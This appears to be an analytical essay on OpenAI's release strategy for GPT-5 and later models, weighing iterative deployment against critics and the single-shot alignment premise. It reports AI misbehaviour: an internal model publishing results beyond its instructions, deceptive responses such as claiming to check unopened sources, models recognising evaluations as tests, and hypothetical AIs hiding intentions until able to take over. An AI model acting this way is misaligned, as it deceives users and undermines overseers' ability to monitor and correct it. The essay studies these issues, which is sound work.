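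OpenAI could provide better evidence of why it stages access by writing down its conditions for widening access before each release. If the reason is safety, it should wait for a test result or a repaired safeguard, even if it has idle computers. If the reason is limited capacity, it should widen access when new hardware comes into service. OpenAI could also publish how often it bans accounts for serious misuse on each plan. Much higher rates on the Free and Go plans would give it a safety reason, which it has not yet documented, for treating those users differently.

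GPT-6.2 Astra does not settle the matter, because safety and cost changed together. On 17 November OpenAI released it simultaneously to developers and to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users of Work and Codex. The model had stricter cyber safeguards that might constrain some security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). OpenAI may have felt able to skip the first phase for selected organisations because the model was now less useful to potential attackers. The model was also cheaper. Rojas reports that it beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, and OpenAI cut its price for developers by a fifth. OpenAI had been short of computing power in September, so the lower cost would have made it easier to serve everyone at once in November.

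## What it meant to change the system for hundreds of millions at once

A staged release limits how many people encounter a fault in a new model. OpenAI has long argued that wide use also makes AI safer, because it reveals faults that tests miss while the company can still correct them. The release of GPT-5 tested part of that argument in public. According to the post by Altman that Willison copied, a day later OpenAI was repairing the router, preparing to bring back GPT-4o and handling about twice the developer traffic of the day before. Altman had expected some trouble from releasing so much at once, but less than there was.

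### OpenAI's argument for wide release

OpenAI's long-term aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people. OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one. It wanted to release successively more powerful systems and gain experience of running them, while giving people and governments time to adapt and work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low".

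By early March 2025, OpenAI had tied this policy to a view of how AI progresses. *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. If that were true, developers would learn little from today's systems about the one that mattered, and the only useful practice would be to treat today's systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. In that case, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI singled out reasoning models as a technology it wanted to study in real use, and five months later it gave one to free users.

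Altman called iterative deployment "one of our best decisions ever" in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), published on the day OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users. Altman (2026) qualified this the following April in *Our principles*, writing that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy and that the company might sometimes have to solve serious problems with governments and other developers before going further. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI wrote that AI at about today's level "should diffuse everywhere", but it discussed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, separately.

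The argument supports small steps in ability, each followed by real use. It doesn't require a company to give a new system to everyone in the same week, since a release to a tenth of users would also be real use. For many people, GPT-5 was a large step because the models, the limits and the way of choosing a model all changed at once.

### Objections to the argument

In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) collected several objections to OpenAI's March post. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said iterative deployment works best when a company releases small changes often. He doubted that OpenAI could always do this, because a new system might differ greatly from the last. Large changes also make feedback harder to interpret, as the mixed complaints about GPT-5 showed.

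Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to how the company described its 2019 decision to initially withhold GPT-2, a language model, for fear of misuse. OpenAI now attributed that caution to its old belief in a sudden jump. Brundage, who took part in the discussions at the time, said the belief had played no role. He considered the GPT-2 release an early example of iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. The new account worried him because it seemed to imply that no one could slow a release down without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

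OpenAI did not apply that standard to biological risks when it released GPT-5. It turned on the stronger safeguards without definitive evidence that the model needed them. Brundage's criticism better fits OpenAI's handling of emotional reliance. The company had already acknowledged that problem in GPT-4o, but it did not make reliance a standard part of its pre-release tests until GPT-5.1, three months after GPT-5.

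Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on extreme risks from AI, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, saw it as an excuse for releasing models before testing them properly in isolation. These objections apply even if AI progresses smoothly, because the people who encounter a fault have not agreed to help find it. But more testing before release would not have been enough, since OpenAI's standard difficult prompts poorly predicted behaviour in real use.

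In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a more sympathetic critic, supported releasing models as capable as those of early 2025, with proper precautions, but worried that a new ability could make existing safeguards useless, perhaps just as failures became more dangerous. Iterative deployment would then help only if the developer also used it to decide when to stop. Mowshowitz also pointed out that a release affects other companies. ChatGPT's launch set off a rush of investment in AI, and a developer cannot reverse such a rush by withdrawing a faulty model.

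### Faults that appeared quickly and faults that did not

The faults connected with GPT-5 differed in how soon OpenAI responded and in how much it could put right:

| Fault | OpenAI's response | What OpenAI could reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Broken router, August 2025 | Within a day | The routing, but not the effects of poor answers |
| Loss of GPT-4o | Promised its return within a day | Subscribers' access; free users did not get it back |
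| Extended thinking shortened by mistake, January 2026 | After 25 days | The setting |
| Poor answers to people in distress | Model update in October 2025 | Later answers, but not harm already done |
| Emotional reliance | Same update, and first estimates of how common it was | The model's behaviour, but not necessarily the attachment |
| Dangerous biological advice (hypothetical) | Perhaps only after an attack | The user's access, but not what they had learned |

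OpenAI responded fastest when users could recognise a fault and had a reason to complain. Subscribers notice immediately when their favourite model disappears. But few people can tell how long a model should have thought about their question, so the mistake with Extended thinking lasted more than three weeks, even though it affected paying customers.

Emotional reliance is harder still to detect. A person who gradually replaces friends with ChatGPT may be happy with it and have no reason to complain, and their growing use would look like success in OpenAI's figures. Wide release supplied the conversations in which OpenAI later found signs of attachment, but OpenAI would have missed them if nobody had decided to look.

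A fault can also appear quickly and still be irreversible. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model that published some results on a public website, although its instructions allowed it to share them only inside the company. OpenAI soon closed the post. The information was harmless in this case, but other researchers had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

### What a release to 1% of users would have caught

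At launch, 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users was about seven million people. A trial of that size would have revealed the router failure if an ordinary software error caused it, but might not have if the cause was heavy demand.

The trial would have predicted the protest over GPT-4o only if OpenAI had also removed the old models for participants. Companies often test a new product alongside the old one, and users who can switch back have little to protest about. With that kind of test, OpenAI would still have learned that many people kept choosing GPT-4o, which should have been warning enough.

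Scale matters most for rare failures. If a fault affects a share *p* of users each week, a trial with *n* users will produce *np* cases on average, and the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−*np*). These are the results for three invented rates:

| Users affected each week | Average cases among 7 million | Chance of at least one | Average cases among 700 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 70 | Almost 100% | 7,000 |
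| 1 in 1 million | 7 | 99.9% | 700 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.7 | 50% | 70 |

A full release is much more likely than the trial to reveal a fault that affects one user in ten million. But it also causes about 70 cases in the first week, compared with less than one. This is acceptable if each case is a garbled recipe, but not if each could lead to a death. In both releases, the fault is found only if someone notices the cases.

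OpenAI has since shown that a small, closely monitored release can reveal a lot. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discusses the internal model that published its results. The model can work on a problem for very long periods. When a limited group of staff used it under monitoring, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI presented this as evidence for iterative deployment. It is good evidence for the cautious version that critics wanted, because OpenAI found these faults without involving the public.

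A partial release also leaves some users on the old system for comparison. Once everyone has changed, a developer can compare only before and after, and other things change too, including the news, the school year and the people who use the product. To detect harms that develop slowly, OpenAI could have kept a random 1% of users on the old models for several months after moving everyone else to GPT-5.

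Two groups of seven million people, one using each model, would have been large enough to compare rates of heightened emotional attachment. OpenAI later estimated that rate at 0.15% of weekly users, which would give about 10,500 cases in each group. Random variation in the difference between the groups would be roughly √(2 × 10,500), or 145 cases. A difference of 300 cases, about 3%, would therefore probably be real, provided the detector worked equally well on conversations with both models. Subscribers who went back to GPT-4o could not serve as the comparison group, because those most attached to it were the most likely to return.

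Leaving people on GPT-4o would have raised an ethical problem, because OpenAI knew the model sometimes missed signs of delusion. OpenAI could have updated GPT-4o's safeguards or ended the comparison early if one group did clearly worse.

Some effects require wide release. Only heavy traffic fully tests the computers that run a service. Attackers find more ways around safeguards when thousands of them share their attempts, and schools and employers write rules for a tool once most of their students or staff have it. OpenAI's argument about giving society time to adapt is strongest for these effects, although schools and employers could also adapt to a release spread over several weeks.

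### Fewer failures per answer, more failures in total

The rate of deceptive responses fell from 4.8% with o3 to 2.1% with GPT-5 Thinking, but the number of free users reaching a reasoning model each day rose about sevenfold. The total number of deceptive responses could therefore rise even though the model had become more reliable.

If the number of reasoning responses also rose sevenfold, from 100,000 to 700,000, then deceptive responses rose from 4,800 to 14,700:

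(700,000 × 2.1%) ÷ (100,000 × 4.8%) ≈ 3.1

The total number of deceptive responses roughly triples, even though the rate falls by more than half. With these two rates, the total rises whenever the number of responses grows more than 2.3-fold. Use by Plus subscribers grew about 3.4-fold, which would give about 1.5 times as many deceptive responses.

The sevenfold rise was in the number of people, so the calculation assumes that each person received as many reasoning responses as before. If the router gave many people only one such response while earlier users had asked for several, the true increase was smaller. The calculation also uses o3's rate for the period before GPT-5, when free users could request only the smaller o4-mini. Finally, it assumes that free users' questions led to deception as often as the conversations OpenAI tested.

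Without the change to GPT-5, a fast model would have answered the additional 600,000 messages and made errors of its own. The change therefore reduced the total number of misleading answers if GPT-4o would have misled people in more than 1.65% of those messages (9,900 ÷ 600,000). OpenAI did not include a comparable rate for GPT-4o in its launch figures. The two kinds of model may also fail differently. A reasoning model's answer might describe checking a source that the model never opened, while a fast model's answer might just contain a wrong date.

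The number of responses without deception also rose, from 95,200 to 685,300. The rate is what matters to someone deciding whether to trust an answer, but the total matters more to people who deal with the consequences, such as a doctor whose patients arrive with false information from a chatbot.

Growth in users can also offset improvements in the fast model. GPT-5's responses were 45% less likely to contain factual errors than GPT-4o's, but ChatGPT grew from 700 million weekly users in August 2025 to about 1.2 billion in December 2026. If each person sent as many messages as before, the total number of responses with errors would have fallen by only about 6%. Later models made fewer errors, so the actual total may have fallen further.

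### Benefits, harms and the cost of a delay

OpenAI had reason to think that free users would gain from the change. In its internal test of tasks from more than 40 occupations, GPT-5 with reasoning matched or beat experts in about half the cases. OpenAI named health, writing and coding as three of ChatGPT's most common uses, and said the model was better at raising concerns about a user's health and asking questions. A person who cannot afford a doctor or a subscription may benefit more from these improvements than a subscriber who already had o3.

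Studies of how people use ChatGPT do not measure these benefits directly. OpenAI's 2026 research on adoption found that messages per person rose, which suggests that people found ChatGPT useful, but people becoming dependent on it would also send more messages. The company's estimates of distress and attachment do not separate harm from help either, so neither kind of study can show whether the release did more good than harm.

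The harm from a short delay is easier to estimate. For every 100 million daily free users, at least 6 million more people used reasoning each day after the change. Testing it on 1% of users for two weeks first would therefore have postponed about 83 million person-days of reasoning model use. Most of those people would still have had GPT-4o and could have requested o4-mini, so many would have lost little.

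A trial before the full rollout would probably have spared most users the broken router and the sudden loss of GPT-4o, which were annoying but mostly easy to fix. It would have done little about emotional reliance, which can take months to develop. Keeping a comparison group for several months would have been much more valuable than slowing the rollout. It would have been a small burden for OpenAI, and the public would now have better evidence about the most serious harms.

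### The single-shot premise

These comparisons assume that a developer survives its mistakes and can learn from them. According to the single-shot premise, this will eventually stop being true. On this view, the first AI system capable of overpowering humanity must already be aligned, because otherwise nobody will be left in a position to correct it.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that he thought people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. Researchers had used a complicated mathematical function in neural networks for decades before they found that a much simpler one worked better. Yudkowsky feared that they would have to align the first dangerous system before they made similar discoveries about alignment.

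Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers could correct the Viking 1 lander's software by radio from Earth, but an error could destroy that ability. In 1982 they sent an update for the lander's battery that accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA lost it for good.

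Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn from weaker systems, but every experiment people can survive takes place under different conditions from the one that matters. A weak AI with bad intentions has no reason to attempt a takeover that would fail. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion, because an intelligent thief would return the ten.

The premise therefore combines two claims that *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) separates. One is that there will be a first moment when AI could take over if it tried. The other is that people cannot learn enough beforehand from safer situations. The first can be true without the second, since people landed on the Moon at the first attempt after practising in less dangerous conditions. Carlsmith also thinks people may be able to prevent any single AI from reaching such a position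 by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. Preventing a group of AIs from reaching it together would be harder, because defending against one powerful AI may require relying on others.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that alignment must work on the first critical try but expects researchers to learn a lot before then. He also warns that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so the market will not force them to solve it in time.

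*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an alignment researcher's reply to the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is based on the same assumption of continuous progress that OpenAI makes. In its argument, if abilities and bad tendencies both grow gradually, AI systems will cause smaller accidents long before they can cause a catastrophe. Humanity might still fail, but only after missing many chances. Critics objected in the discussion below the reply that even with gradual progress, there is still a difference between a failure people can study and one that kills them. One described a particularly bad case where AI systems learn to reliably hide their intentions well before they can take over. Researchers could then study only the systems too weak to hide their intentions, and would have to hope that the same methods worked on much stronger ones.

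The disagreement is mostly about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will remain true for dangerous ones. Lawfare's review of the book called the central thesis unproven and said Yudkowsky and Soares had left questions unsettled, including what happens before the first superhuman AI.

### What GPT-5 could and could not test

What happened with GPT-5 could not show whether people get only one chance with a dangerous system. OpenAI controlled the computers GPT-5 ran on, could replace the model at any time, and restored an older one for subscribers within days. METR had found it unlikely that GPT-5 could escape human control. Even fixing every problem in such a model would not refute Yudkowsky's argument, which allows for successful repairs to weaker systems.

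The release provides mixed evidence on how far lessons from one model apply to the next. OpenAI used what it learned about conversations with people in distress to improve its models, and clinicians preferred the results. But GPT-5.1 was no less deceptive than GPT-5, and OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming no change. If prediction can fail between successive models from one company, it is risky to rely on it across a much larger change in ability. However, most of the misbehaviour in the forecasting study was minor, and developers may find an attempt to seize power easier to anticipate than a habit such as using a web browser as a calculator.

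OpenAI's ability to find faults also matters, given what happened to Viking 1. In August 2025, OpenAI could rely on users to notice problems and report them honestly. But its deception monitors depended on reasoning that later became somewhat less informative, and GPT-5 often identified Apollo Research's tests as tests. Neither problem was dangerous in a model of GPT-5's ability, but both make other problems harder to find, so in a more capable model they would matter more than a broken router.

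Christiano's warning also fits the episode. OpenAI moved within days to satisfy subscribers who had lost a favourite model, but it released GPT-5 with a deception rate of about one response in 48. In the discussion of the non-review, one commenter wanted developers to bring failures on such tests close to zero before building more powerful models, a standard that would have required OpenAI to delay GPT-5.

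OpenAI could make future releases more informative by publishing forecasts of how each model will behave when it gets more freedom or new tools, and later reporting how accurate they were. If the forecasts stayed accurate across large increases in ability, that would be a reason to expect lessons from weaker systems to apply to stronger ones. It would still not show how a system would behave once it could take over and knew that it could.
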